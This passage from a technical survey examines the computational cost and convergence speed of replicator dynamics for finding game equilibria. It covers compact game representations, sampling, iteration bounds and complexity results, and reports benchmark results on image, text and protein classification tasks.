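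The formula can also overstate the number of operations. *A Scalable Multiclass Algorithm for Node Classification* (Zappella, 2018) treats the number of classes as a constant, gives the running time as $O(kn^2)$ and concludes that the method is not viable for large networks. One of Zappella's test graphs has 10,000 news articles, each linked to its ten nearest neighbours. Even after the links are made mutual, the graph has at most 200,000 non-zero weights, so a step takes at most 1/500 of the operations the formula gives. Zappella's alternative keeps only a tree of links that connects all the nodes and finds an equilibrium of the game on that tree in linear time. With the discarded links restored, some players could gain by switching strategies.

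In the jigsaw game of Khoroshiltseva and colleagues, the payoff of a pair of pieces depends on the positions and rotations of both. Their payoff formula sums over all strategies of all other pieces, which takes $n^2c^2$ multiplications per step for $n$ pieces with $c$ strategies each. But they give the total for $k$ steps as $O(kcn^2)$, before they describe any simplification. For a puzzle of 25 pieces with 100 positions and four rotations, $c$ is 400, so a step takes 100 million multiplications by the first formula and 250,000 by the second.

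The payoff of a pair of placements depends only on the position of one piece relative to the other, so the program stores one number per relative placement instead of one per pair. This saves memory, but computing the payoffs still takes one multiplication for every pair of placements with a non-zero payoff. To reduce the number of multiplications, the program also sets low scores to zero. If each placement of a piece has a non-zero payoff with an average of $z$ placements of another piece, a step takes about $n^2cz$ multiplications.

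The stated formula therefore holds if $z$ stays fixed as the number of strategies grows. This is true for square pieces of known orientation on a grid of piece-sized cells, where a neighbour can affect a piece only from the same cell or the eight around it. Making the grid finer increases $z$ in proportion to $c$, because overlapping pieces receive a payoff of $-1$ and the cut-off for low scores doesn't remove these penalties. For example, if the grid spacing is a tenth of a piece's width, two square pieces with the same orientation overlap at $19 \times 19 = 361$ relative positions.

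A fast Fourier transform could avoid most of this computation because the sum over positions is a convolution. Building the payoffs takes additional time, since scoring one relative placement involves solving a small matching problem between the lines on the two pieces. Khoroshiltseva and colleagues call the discretisation a "strong bottleneck" for larger puzzles.

### Interchangeable players

Symmetric games can also have short descriptions, even when they are not polymatrix. In a symmetric game, all players have the same strategies and payoff function, and a player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and how many opponents choose each strategy. The $n-1$ opponents can be distributed over $c$ strategies in $\binom{n+c-2}{c-1}$ ways, called configurations. A game with twenty players and four strategies has 1,540 configurations with four payoffs each, or 6,160 payoffs in total, compared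 with $2.2 \times 10^{13}$ in the full table.

If everyone plays the same mixed strategy $x$, the payoff of strategy $h$ is

$$u_h(x) = \sum_{m} v_h(m)\, \frac{(n-1)!}{m_1! \cdots m_c!} \prod_{a} x_a^{m_a},$$

where $m_a$ is the number of opponents who choose strategy $a$, $v_h(m)$ is the payoff of $h$ against configuration $m$, and the fraction counts the ways to assign the opponents to their strategies. With a single shared mixed strategy, the method becomes the one-population dynamics and can find only symmetric equilibria. Every symmetric game has at least one.

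*Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (Wiedenbeck and Brinkman, 2023) shows how to compute this sum quickly. The baseline method stores the payoffs for each pure profile in a hash table and recomputes the counting fraction for every entry at every step. The faster method stores configurations of opponents instead, so that all strategies share the same probabilities, and multiplies each payoff by its fraction once in advance. It also stores logarithms, because with five strategies and more than 32 players some fractions no longer fit in a 64-bit integer. The resulting arrays suit a graphics processor, which performs the same operation on many numbers at once.

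In games with four strategies, their best version computed payoffs for 384 players (9.5 million configurations) faster than the baseline did for 12 players (364 configurations). Complete runs of replicator dynamics, with 100 starting points and 1,000 iterations each, were about ten thousand times faster than with the previous implementation. Most of the speedup comes from better use of the hardware, since only two of their seven changes reduce how fast the work grows with the size of the game.

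Logarithms require positive payoffs, so each game's payoffs are rescaled to run from $10^{-5}$ to 1,000. The constant this adds is close to the smallest that keeps all payoffs positive, so the ratio update takes nearly the longest steps possible.

The number of configurations grows roughly like $n^{c-1}$, so adding a strategy increases the computation much more than adding a player. A game with twenty players and twenty strategies has 35 billion configurations. For such games, Wiedenbeck and Brinkman suggest searching for equilibria that use only a few strategies. For example, if the program restricts the opponents to three of the twenty strategies, 210 configurations remain. It stores the payoffs of all twenty strategies against each of these configurations, and these 4,200 numbers are enough to run the dynamics on the three strategies and check whether any of the other seventeen would have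 a higher payoff.

Many games have several groups of interchangeable players, such as buyers and sellers, and the method uses one population for each group. With ten buyers, ten sellers and four strategies per player, the nine buyers and ten sellers that a buyer faces can be distributed over their strategies in $220 \times 286 = 62{,}920$ ways, and the whole game has about 503,000 payoffs. Wellman and colleagues note that every game fits this scheme if each player is a group of one, but the payoff table is then as large as the full one.

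### Games with local effects

In a graphical game, which *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (2013) describes, a player's payoff depends only on the player's own choice and those of a few neighbours in a graph. With $n$ players who each have $c$ strategies and $d$ neighbours, the payoff tables have $nc^{d+1}$ entries, and a step reads each entry once. For twenty players with four strategies and three neighbours each, that is 5,120 entries. The payoff can depend on the neighbours' choices in any way, whereas in a polymatrix game it must be a sum over pairs.

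In an action-graph game, the nodes of the graph are strategies rather than players. A player's payoff depends on the chosen strategy and on how many players choose each neighbouring strategy. Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat, in *Action-Graph Games*, give the example of coffee shops in a city divided into blocks. Each owner chooses a block or stays out, and earns an amount that depends on the numbers of shops in the same block, in the surrounding blocks and everywhere else. With 20 owners and 30 blocks, the action-graph representation stores 46,200 payoffs, while the full table would store about $10^{31}$.

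A short table does not by itself make the step cheap, because many combinations of choices lead to the same numbers of players. Jiang and colleagues deal with this by adding players one at a time. The minority game, with its two options A and B, is a simple case. Let $P_j(m)$ be the probability that $m$ of the first $j$ opponents choose A, and let $p_j$ be the probability that opponent $j$ does. Then

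$$P_j(m) = (1-p_j)\,P_{j-1}(m) + p_j\,P_{j-1}(m-1) .$$

With 101 players and two actions each, a player's 100 opponents have $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible combinations of actions. The recursion takes about 10,000 multiplications per player and about a million for the whole step. It allows every player to have a different mixed strategy, so it works for the dynamics with one population per player.

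For general action-graph games, the program merges all strategies that do not affect the chosen strategy's payoff into a single "elsewhere" option, then applies the same recursion to the numbers of players at the neighbouring strategies. Jiang and colleagues prove that computing one payoff takes at most on the order of $n|A| + n^{I+1}$ operations, where $|A|$ is the number of distinct strategies and $I$, which they treat as a constant, is the largest number of neighbours of any strategy. A full step needs one such computation for each strategy of each player.

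### Sampling the payoffs

If a game has no such structure, a program can estimate payoffs without reading the whole table. It samples a pure strategy for every player from the current profile, looks up what each player would earn from each of their strategies against the others' sampled strategies, and averages over many samples. Each sample takes $nc$ look-ups, so a thousand samples for twenty players with four strategies take 80,000. The program doesn't need a stored table if a formula or simulator can supply any entry.

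Sampling makes the payoff estimates noisy. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average of a thousand draws has a standard error of at most 0.016, and halving the error takes four times as many draws. Near an equilibrium, the strategies in use have nearly equal payoffs, so the noise can easily exceed the differences between them. The measured regret is also too high on average, because the largest of several noisy payoffs tends to be one that the noise has raised.

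Gemp and colleagues illustrate a related bias with a small game. Player 1's first strategy always earns 0. The second earns 1 against one of the opponent's two strategies and $-2$ against the other, and the third does the reverse. Against an even mixture of the opponent's strategies, the first strategy is best because the others earn $-0.5$ on average. But in any single draw of the opponent's strategy, either the second or the third strategy earns 1, so a program that picks the best reply to one draw never chooses the first.

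The ratio update has a worse problem, because a single draw can delete a strategy. In the coordination game, the strategy that doesn't match the opponent's draw earns 0, so its probability becomes zero. If both players start from the even mixture and use one draw per step, each plays a pure strategy after the first step, and half the time these strategies differ. Both players then earn 0, and the next step divides by zero.

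Adding a constant to all payoffs or averaging many draws prevents this. The exponential update with a small step size is more suitable because it adds up estimated payoffs over many steps, so the errors largely cancel. It can use few draws per step but needs more steps.

Gemp and colleagues use sampling for games that are too large for a full table. Their method minimises the players' average gain from deviating instead of using replicator dynamics, but it needs the same kind of estimates. They applied it to a seven-player game based on the board game Diplomacy. Each player has 21 strategies, so the game has 1.8 billion outcomes.

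Payoffs often come from a simulation, for example of traders in a market, so each look-up requires a slow, noisy run. In *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck train a neural network to predict the payoffs of all strategies from the mixed strategies, using data on a tiny fraction of the outcomes. They then simulate more outcomes near each candidate equilibrium and retrain the network. An iteration of replicator dynamics takes one evaluation of the network, however large the game. The network's errors affect the regret it predicts, so a user should estimate the regret of the final profile from fresh simulations.

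### Memory and parallel computation

The number of payoffs a program reads in one step is also the number it has to store, unless a simulator or formula supplies them:

| Form of the game | Payoffs read per step | 20 players, 4 strategies | 1,000 players, 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | $nc^n$ | $2.2 \times 10^{13}$ | $10^{1003}$ |
| Graphical game, 3 neighbours each | $nc^4$ | 5,120 | $10^7$ |
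| Symmetric game, one shared mixed strategy | $c\binom{n+c-2}{c-1}$ | 6,160 | $2.9 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Polymatrix game, general pair matrices | $n(n-1)c^2$ | 6,080 | $10^8$ |

Using single weights instead of pair matrices reduces storage more than computation, because all $c$ strategies share the same weight. At eight bytes per number, a game with 1,000 players and ten strategies takes 800 megabytes with general pair matrices and 8 megabytes with single weights. The full payoff table for twenty players with four strategies would take about 176 terabytes.

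All players update from the same old profile, so a program can compute their payoffs in parallel, and for single weights any standard matrix library can do this. The program can also advance several starting points at once by placing their probability matrices side by side and multiplying them all by $W$. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman do this on a graphics processor. Combining starting points helps mainly with small games, since a large game keeps the processor busy even with one. Intermediate results take about as much space as the game, so Wiedenbeck and Brinkman advise keeping the game below half of the available memory, or less when running several starting points together. Even so, they consider a symmetric game with 100 players and six strategies, which has about 552 million payoffs, entirely reasonable to store.

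## How many iterations are needed

The total running time is the time per iteration multiplied by the number of iterations $k$. The form of the game determines the time per iteration, while $k$ also depends on the payoffs, the starting point and the desired accuracy. Published estimates of $k$ differ widely.

### Reported iteration counts

Erdem and Pelillo write that the number of iterations $k$ is hard to predict in theory, but that in their experiments it "typically grows linearly" with the number of data points $n$. If so, their running time of $O(kcn^2)$ becomes $O(cn^3)$, which they note is close to that of popular alternatives. They give no measurements of this growth and no stopping rule. Schiavinato (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Graph Transduction*, a master's thesis that Pelillo supervised, repeats the observation, also without measurements, and adds that no formal law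 for $k$ exists. Schiavinato concludes that the method is unsuitable when new data keep arriving and need labels immediately.

Vascon's doctoral thesis from the same group, *Semi-Supervised Learning and Applications*, gives a very different number, reporting that 10 to 20 iterations are typically enough. Vascon uses the same game and ratio update, with the movement test described earlier.

In practice, running time depends heavily on whether the number of steps $k$ stays constant or grows linearly with the number of images $n$. Schiavinato's largest image collection has 108,754 images in 397 classes. With 20 neighbours per image, a step takes about 860 million multiplications, or 0.9 seconds at a billion per second. Twenty steps take 17 seconds, but 108,754 steps take 26 hours. With a fixed number of neighbours, a step takes time proportional to $n$, so if $k$ grew linearly, the total would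 grow like $cn^2$ rather than cubically.

The two estimates may use different definitions of convergence. In the chain of four nodes, A, the final label of node 3, first becomes its most probable label at step 4 of the ratio update. The probability of A passes 0.99 at step 11 and is within one millionth of 1 at about step 25. A user who needs only the label could have stopped at step 4.

### The speed near a strict equilibrium

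Near a strict equilibrium all payoffs are almost constant, so each step multiplies the odds between two strategies by almost the same factor. If the better strategy earns $u$ and the worse one $v$, the ratio update multiplies the odds against the worse one by $u/v$. Starting from equal probabilities, the number of steps until the worse strategy is only a fraction $\delta$ as likely as the better one is

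$$k \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln(u/v)} .$$

For the exponential update the denominator is $\eta(u-v)$. These are the numbers of steps for $\delta$ equal to one in a million:

| Payoffs | Ratio update | Exponential update, $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 20 | 14 |
| 12 and 11 | 159 | 14 |
| 102 and 101 | 1,403 | 14 |
| 2 and 1.9 | 270 | 139 |
| 2 and 1.99 | 2,757 | 1,382 |

The second and third rows add 10 and 100 to both payoffs in the first row. A poorly chosen constant can therefore multiply the number of iterations by 70. The last two rows show that a small difference between the payoffs slows both updates.

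The ratio update is very fast when the worse strategy earns nothing at the equilibrium. In the coordination game, the odds in favour of A go from 1 to 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and about two billion, because each step squares the odds and doubles the result. With the exponential update and $\eta = 1$, the odds take nine steps to pass a million. Classification games have many players whose worse strategies earn almost nothing, since a class earns a point almost nothing if none of the point's neighbours favours it.

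### Close decisions in large games

The player who takes longest to converge is usually the one with the smallest payoff gap between their best strategies, and this gap tends to be smaller in larger games. This could explain linear growth in the number of iterations, although Erdem and Pelillo do not suggest a cause.

Suppose that the payoffs have settled and that each of the $n$ players has two strategies, the better one earning 1 and the other $1-m$, with the players' margins $m$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The smallest margin is then about $1/n$. The player with that margin needs about $\ln(99)/m \approx 4.6\,n$ steps to play the better strategy with probability 99 per cent, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of players. A game with 1,000 players needs about 4,600 steps.

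The run ends much earlier if it stops once the distance between successive profiles falls below a tolerance. After $t$ steps, players with margins well above $1/t$ have already switched, and players with margins well below $1/t$ hardly move. About $n/t$ players are in between, and each changes its probabilities by order $1/t$ per step. The distance between successive profiles is then about $0.46\,\sqrt{n}/t^{3/2}$, so the number of steps needed grows only with the cube root of $n$. A tolerance of 0.01 is reached in about 130 steps with 1,000 players and 260 with 8,000.

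Regret falls even faster, because players with small margins have little to gain by switching and players with large margins have mostly switched already. Under the same assumptions, no player's regret exceeds about $0.28/t$, whatever the margin, so it is at most about 0.01 after 28 steps. The same run could therefore need 28, 130 or 4,600 iterations, depending on the accuracy criterion. These numbers are only a guide to how $k$ grows, because real margins may not be evenly distributed and payoffs keep changing early in a run.

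The shape of the graph can also make $k$ grow linearly. Labels spread one link per step, so a chain of 1,000 nodes with one labelled end needs at least about 1,000 steps. In a graph with 20 neighbours per node, most labels are only a few links away.

### Ties

Convergence can be much slower than geometric if a strategy unused at the equilibrium earns exactly as much there as the best one, because its disadvantage vanishes as the run approaches the equilibrium. For example, suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive 0 if both choose B and 1 otherwise. At the equilibrium where both choose A, a player who switches to B loses nothing.

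Suppose both players choose B with probability $y$. Then A earns 1, B earns $1-y$, and the average is $1-y^2$. The ratio update gives

$$y \;\to\; \frac{y(1-y)}{1-y^2} = \frac{y}{1+y}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac1y \;\to\; \frac1y + 1 .$$

From the uniform start, the probability of B after $t$ steps is $y = 1/(t+2)$, so it takes 999,998 steps to fall to one in a million, compared with 20 when the payoffs are 2 and 1. The regret is $y^2$, which falls to one in a million after 998 steps.

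This slow approach requires the players to start with equal probabilities, as they do from the uniform start. If one player starts with probability 0.6 on B and the other with 0.5, the replicator equation leads to an equilibrium where the first player plays B with probability 0.2 and the second always plays A. In this case, the second player's probability of B shrinks exponentially.

### Passing a saddle

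A run can also stay for many steps near an unstable fixed point far from its final equilibrium. Near such a point, some deviation of size $\delta$ grows by a factor $g$ per step, so the run needs about $\ln(1/\delta)/\ln g$ steps to get away. In the chain of four nodes, node 3's odds of A double at each step near the profile where node 2 chooses A and node 3 chooses B. A run that comes ten times closer to this profile therefore needs about 3.3 more steps to leave.

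For random starting points, this delay is usually short. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* shows that almost all starting points avoid unstable fixed points, but this result does not bound the time, and the points close to the exceptional ones have positive volume. Starting ten times closer to a smooth boundary is about ten times less likely and adds only a fixed number of steps.

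Delays can compound, however, if a strategy shrinks during an earlier delay and must grow later. An example is a symmetric polymatrix game with ten players who start from the uniform mixture. Player 1 has labelled neighbours of weight 2 for A and 1 for B. Each later player has labelled neighbours of weight 0.7 for A and 1 for B, and a link of weight 0.4 to the previous player. These weights are then scaled down by a further factor of 100 with each successive player.

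Player 1 always prefers A. Player 2 prefers A once player 1 has chosen it, because A then earns 1.1 in player 2's units and B earns about 1. Each later player responds in the same way to the player before, so the only equilibrium is the one where all choose A. But while the previous player plays B, B earns a player twice as much as A, and the odds of A halve at every step. After the previous player has switched to A, the odds grow by only 9.6 per cent per step. A player who has waited $t$ steps therefore needs about another $7.6\,t$ steps to bring the odds back to their starting value.

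Player 2's probability of A passes one half after 11 steps, player 3's after about 120, player 4's after about 1,000 and player 10's after about 400 million. The example is artificial, and a person could solve the game by going through the players in order, but it shows that the ratio update can need exponentially many steps even in a symmetric game with one equilibrium.

After 1,000 steps, players 5 to 10 are still at B, but even player 5, who could gain the most by switching, would gain only about $10^{-9}$. Each extra player adds two digits to the weights and makes the run about 8.6 times longer.

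### What worst-case theory allows

In a symmetric polymatrix game with $n$ players and payoffs between 0 and 1, the potential $W$ is half the total payoff, so it lies between 0 and $n/2$. If players switch strategies one at a time, and only when a switch gains them more than $\varepsilon$, each switch raises $W$ by more than $\varepsilon$. There are therefore at most $n/(2\varepsilon)$ switches, and the final profile has regret of at most $\varepsilon$. For 1,000 players and a regret of 0.01, this is at most 50,000 switches.

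That bound is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ but exponential in the number of digits of accuracy, because each extra digit multiplies the bound by ten. A bound polynomial in the number of digits would be much stronger and would have unlikely consequences.

Cai and Daskalakis proved in 2011 that finding a pure equilibrium of a symmetric polymatrix game is complete for the class PLS. Problems in this class ask for a solution that no single small change improves, where a program can quickly check the possible changes. If no sums of payoffs tie, almost every trajectory of the replicator equation ends at a pure equilibrium, by the result on weakly stable equilibria. A program that could follow these trajectories in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the game's description would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in PLS, and few researchers expect such an algorithm to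 exist.

A mixed equilibrium might be easier to find, because any equilibrium will do. The problem then lies in the smaller class CLS. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved that finding a stationary point of a quadratic function on a cube is CLS-complete. A stationary point is one from which no small permitted move raises the function to first order. The equilibria of a symmetric polymatrix game are exactly the stationary points of $W$, and with two strategies per player the space of profiles is a cube. The theorem also allows functions with squares of single variables, which $W$ never contains, so it covers a slightly wider class than these games need.

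For the ratio update itself, the Baum–Eagon inequality gives a bound in terms of accuracy if no good strategy is rare. Suppose that a player could gain $r$ by switching to the best strategy, and that this strategy has probability at least $\gamma$. The update raises the probability by at least $\gamma r$ when payoffs are at most 1. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds relative entropy from below by the size of the change, then shows that $W$ rises by at least $2\gamma^2r^2$. The number of such steps is at most

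$$\frac{n/2}{2\gamma^2r^2} = \frac{n}{4\gamma^2r^2} .$$

With ten players and $\gamma = r = 0.1$, this is 25,000 steps, which is usually far more than needed. The condition on $\gamma$ fails near saddles, where a much better strategy can have a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the run makes almost no progress.

In games without symmetry, no update rule with polynomial-time steps can have a polynomial bound on the number of iterations unless P = PPAD. Rubinstein proved in 2015 that, for some fixed regret target, finding a strategy profile that meets the target is PPAD-hard even in polymatrix games where each player has two strategies and three opponents.

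### Time limits for particular runs

Worst-case results describe the hardest games. For a particular game and a starting point near a strict equilibrium, a short calculation can give an upper bound on the remaining time. Hirota gives formulas for this bound in continuous time.

The two-player version of the bound starts from the same lower limits on each player's advantage that Hirota's certificates use. In the coordination game, the advantage of A at the uniform start is $2 \times \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, and it never falls below that because both players move towards A. The odds of B against A therefore shrink at least as fast as $e^{-t/2}$, and the probability of B is below 0.01 after at most $2\ln 100 \approx 9.2$ time units. The true time is about 3.3. The bound is loose because the advantage grows towards 2 during the run, and the user can tighten it by recalculating along the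 way.

The formula for more players works similarly. In the earlier example, eleven players have two strategies each, and each player loses at least 0.5 by deviating alone. If every player starts with probability 0.98 on the equilibrium strategy, the probability that at least one of a player's ten opponents deviates is at most 0.2. The advantage of the equilibrium strategy is therefore at least $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, and every player's probability of deviating falls below one in a million within about 50 time units.

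Such bounds help only once a run is close enough to a strict equilibrium. Hirota also simulated random two-player games with payoffs drawn evenly between 0 and 1, keeping only games with a strict equilibrium. There were 100 games for each number of strategies and 2,000 random starts in each game. A run counted as unresolved if it had not entered the safe region around any strict equilibrium by time 1,000 and its starting point did not pass the certificate:

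| Strategies per player | Unresolved runs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 8.0% |
| 4 | 15.3% |
| 5 | 28.2% |
| 6 | 30.2% |

Hirota notes that these runs may be cycling or converging very slowly. Runs that do converge often do so quickly. In a related experiment with three strategies, half of the runs that reached the target's safe region within 400 time units did so within 6.1. If a run in a game without a potential has made no progress after many times the usual number of steps, restarting from a different point may therefore be more sensible than waiting. The two players' payoffs are independent here, so we can learn little from the percentages about symmetric polymatrix games, where cycling is impossible.

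### Larger steps with the exponential update

The exponential update lets the user choose the step size, and a large one can save most of the iterations. *Replicator Equations, Maximal Cliques, and Graph Isomorphism* compares it with the ratio update on the problem of matching two networks that are identical except for the names of their nodes. Each network has 100 nodes, so a single population plays a game with 10,000 strategies, one for every pair of a node from the first network and a node from the second.

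Two strategies earn 1 against each other if they are consistent, meaning that they involve different nodes in each network and that their nodes in the first network are linked exactly when their nodes in the second are. A strategy earns 1/2 against itself. A correct matching is a set of 100 mutually consistent strategies, and the even mixture of them is an equilibrium.

Pelillo tested pairs of networks with between 1 and 99 per cent of all possible links, generally using 100 pairs at each density. With a step size of 10, the exponential update was much faster than the ratio update and found the correct matching more often. At the two extreme densities the ratio update took so long that Pelillo tested it on only ten pairs.

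The exponential update is faster because, when all payoffs are close to 1, one of its steps has about the same effect as $\eta$ ratio steps. For example, at the even mixture of 100 consistent strategies, each earns $0.99 + 0.005 = 0.995$, while a strategy that is consistent with 99 of them earns 0.99. The ratio update reduces the odds of that strategy by half a per cent per step, so it takes about 2,750 steps to reduce them by a factor of a million. The exponential update with $\eta = 10$ reduces them by five per cent per step and takes about 280.

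Convergence is slow at extreme densities because almost all pairs of strategies are consistent there. If one per cent of the links are present, two strategies with different nodes are consistent with probability $0.99^2 + 0.01^2 \approx 0.98$. All payoffs are therefore close to 0.98 at the uniform start, and the ratio update gives good strategies only slightly more weight than bad ones.

A step size of 10 would not suit every problem. Near the even mixture of $m$ consistent strategies, each step multiplies a small imbalance among them by $1 - \eta/(2m)$. With $m = 100$ and $\eta = 10$ the factor is 0.95, and the imbalance shrinks to zero. With $m = 2$ it is $-1.5$, so the imbalance changes sign and grows at each step, and the run never settles. The largest safe step depends on the equilibrium, which the user does not know in advance. A program can instead check the potential after each step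 and halve $\eta$ whenever the potential falls.

### Infection and immunisation

Another way to save time is to change one strategy at a time and make each change as large as is useful. Rota Bulò and Bomze (2011), in *Infection and immunization*, introduced a dynamics of this kind for a single population that plays a two-player game. Rota Bulò, Bomze and Pelillo (2010), in *Fast Population Game Dynamics for Dominant Sets and Other Quadratic Optimization Problems*, describe the version for computing. One step works as follows:

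1. Find the pure strategy whose payoff differs most from the population average, in either direction.
2. If it earns more than the average, replace a share of the population with players of this strategy. If it earns less, reduce its share instead.
3. Continue the change until the strategy loses its advantage or disadvantage, or until it has taken over or disappeared.

Payoff differences are linear in the size of the change in the population, so a formula gives the stopping point directly. In Hawk-Dove with 10 per cent hawks, hawks earn 1.7 and the average is 0.98, so the share of hawks grows. Hawks keep their advantage until they make up half of the population, which is the equilibrium. The dynamics reaches it in one step, while the replicator equation needs 8.4 time units to reach 49 per cent. If one strategy always earns 102 and another always earns 101, the better one takes over in one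 step, and adding a larger constant to both payoffs doesn't change this.

Each step also takes little computation. The program stores the payoffs of all $N$ strategies. If it moves a fraction $\delta$ of the population to strategy $i$, the new payoff vector is $(1-\delta)$ times the old one plus $\delta$ times column $i$ of the payoff matrix. This takes a number of operations proportional to $N$, whereas a step of replicator dynamics multiplies by the whole matrix and takes $N^2$. With 2,000 strategies, that is thousands of operations instead of four million. A run that starts from a pure strategy never needs the full multiplication, because its first payoff vector is a column of the matrix, but replicator dynamics can't use such a start because it would never leave it.

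Infection-immunization dynamics stops exactly at the Nash equilibria. If the payoff matrix is symmetric, the average payoff rises at every step until it stops. *Pure infection-immunization dynamics for partnership games* (Bomze, Rinaldi and Rota Bulò, 2019) closed a gap in the original convergence proof for the variant that uses only pure strategies, so the earlier results hold. Rota Bulò and Bomze show that the dynamics separates the used from the unused strategies in finite time, which replicator dynamics never does.

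Rota Bulò and colleagues measured running times on two vision problems. The first was dividing photographs into regions, where the strategies are pixels and the matrices had about 200 to 2,000 rows. The second was matching regions between two images, with up to about 3,000 strategies. The new dynamics was orders of magnitude faster on both, and on the first its advantage grew with the size of the matrix. The two methods gave the same regions, although the new dynamics reached more accurate equilibria. Runs stopped when they passed an equilibrium test, which also detects unused strategies that would earn more. Replicator dynamics could also stop at an iteration limit, so the measured gap in running time may be smaller than the gap at equal accuracy.

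Erdem and Pelillo, Schiavinato and Vascon all suggest using this dynamics to speed up the classification game. But it is defined for a single population, and the classification game has one population for each player. A player's payoffs in that game do not depend on the player's own mixture, so a better strategy keeps its full advantage as it spreads. The natural counterpart of an infection step is therefore for one player to switch completely to their best strategy. This is the one-at-a-time procedure, which has the bound of $n/(2\varepsilon)$ switches.

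Such a switch takes very little computation, because with 20 neighbours it changes only 40 payoffs, two for each neighbour. For 1,000 players and a regret of 0.01, even the maximum of 50,000 switches takes about two million updates, plus a little work to find the next player. That is as much as ten iterations of the ratio update with ten classes. However, each player commits to a single class as soon as it moves, whereas the ratio update accumulates evidence from many neighbours before the probabilities become extreme. The two procedures can therefore end at different equilibria, and switching may find a profile with a lower potential.

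## What tests on real problems and against other algorithms show

Most tests of replicator dynamics turn a practical problem into a game, run the dynamics and count how many answers are right. A few compare several equilibrium-finding algorithms on the same games and measure regret. The number of right answers depends on the payoffs as well as on the solver, so a run can get most answers wrong after reaching an exact equilibrium of a badly designed game, or get most of them right while still far from equilibrium.

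### Partly labelled images and articles

Erdem and Pelillo tested their classification game on four collections with symmetric similarities:

| Collection | Players | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 1 to 4 | 3,874 | 4 |
| Photographs of three people's faces | 1,755 | 3 |
| Photographs of natural scenes | 2,688 | 8 |
| Newsgroup articles | 3,970 | 4 |

Erdem and Pelillo labelled up to 50 randomly chosen points, used the game to label the rest, and averaged the error rates over 100 trials. They compared the game with four established methods for spreading labels over a graph, and it generally had the lowest or second-lowest error rate. Laplacian regularised least squares did best on the faces and scenes but poorly on the other two collections. Local and global consistency almost matched the game on everything except the articles, where the game was better. The comparison favoured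 two of the other methods, because Erdem and Pelillo gave them the parameter values with the best average results. These figures date from 2012.

The same experiments show how much the payoffs matter. Erdem and Pelillo found that the game classified better, with the same solver, when they divided each similarity $w_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the sum of point $i$'s similarities. They left the reason open. Dividing all of player $i$'s payoffs by $\sqrt{d_i}$ changes neither the equilibria nor the ratio update, so the whole improvement must come from dividing by $\sqrt{d_j}$, which reduces the influence of neighbours with many strong links.

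On the link data, where the plain method failed, Erdem and Pelillo also tried treating every citation as mutual. For the two collections of scientific papers, this gave lower error rates than either their random-walk version or a competing algorithm designed for directed links. Ignoring the direction of citations also gives the game a potential function, which makes it safer to solve.

A third group of tests used negative similarities. Erdem and Pelillo took two data sets with two classes each, of 351 and 768 points, labelled 50 points, and added between 3 and 12,800 pairs of points known to belong to different classes. The game clearly beat two specialised methods on the smaller set and roughly tied with them on the larger. They do not explain how the ratio update handled negative payoffs, but with two classes there is a simple way to avoid them. Adding $w$ to the player's payoffs gives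 an equivalent game in which the player earns $w$ for choosing a different class from a neighbour, instead of losing $w$ for choosing the same one.

### Protein functions

Vascon, Frasca and colleagues (2020) used much larger games in *Protein Function Prediction as a Graph-Transduction Game*. The players are the proteins of one or more species, from 3,195 for the fruit fly to 20,648 for the mouse. The strategies are between 125 and 7,309 entries from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what proteins do and where in the cell they do it. Two proteins earn a payoff equal to their similarity multiplied by the similarity of the functions they choose, so they also earn something for choosing different but related functions.

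The tests covered five protein networks with three branches of the catalogue each, and the functions of a fifth of the proteins were hidden at a time. The main score, the F-score, combines precision (the share of predicted functions that are correct) and recall (the share of true functions that the method finds). Versions of the game had the highest F-score in 14 of the 15 cases, against nine other network methods. For the molecular functions of fruit fly proteins, the best version scored 0.76 and the best other method 0.54. On a second score, which evaluates each function separately, a version of the game came first in 11 cases.

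Two versions of the game differ only in their starting point. One starts every unlabelled protein at the uniform mixture, while the other gives more probability to functions that the protein's neighbours already have. For cell locations in the zebrafish and frog network, starting from the neighbours' functions raised the F-score from 0.67 to 0.81 but lowered the second score from 0.46 to 0.32. Since the payoffs were identical, either the game has several equilibria or the runs stopped before reaching one.

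Early stopping is quite plausible here, because an equilibrium is poorly suited to predicting protein functions. A protein usually has several functions, but almost every run in a symmetric game without ties ends at a pure equilibrium, which gives each unlabelled protein exactly one. Vascon and colleagues use the final probabilities as scores and predict every function above a threshold. These scores can rank the less likely functions only while those functions still have some probability. They describe running the process until it converges but do not give the number of iterations, so it is unclear how close to equilibrium their best results are.

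### Labels from a different source of images

The work on transferring labels between image collections has the cleanest comparison with other methods, because Vascon and colleagues gave the same similarity matrix to three other label-spreading algorithms. One of their data sets, Office-31, has 4,110 pictures of objects in 31 classes, taken from a shopping site, a good camera and a webcam. The images play the same game as Erdem and Pelillo's data points, with similarities computed from the features of a pretrained neural network. In each of six tasks, all labels come from one source and the test is on another. These are the average accuracies:

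| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label propagation | 19.3% |
| Harmonic functions | 76.8% |
| Logistic regression without a graph | 77.3% |
| Label spreading | 79.8% |
| Replicator dynamics, uniform start | 81.1% |
| Replicator dynamics, start from logistic regression | 83.4% |
| Best of five deep networks trained for the task | 84.6% |

With equal inputs, the game beats label spreading by 1.3 points. Label propagation's very low accuracy is probably due to its settings rather than the method. On a connected graph, repeated propagation with fixed labels leads to the same solution that the harmonic-function method computes directly, so a gap of 57 points suggests that something went wrong in the run. On five of the six tasks, label propagation was no more accurate than guessing among 31 classes.

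Changing the features affected accuracy much more than changing the algorithm. On a second set with ten classes, the game with a uniform start got 48.5 per cent right with older hand-designed image features and 91.7 per cent with features from the neural network. The same change raised a plain linear classifier's score from 46.5 to 91.1 per cent. The deep network in the table dates from 2016 and the game's scores from 2019, so the table does not show how well current methods perform.

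### Jigsaw puzzles without colour or shape clues

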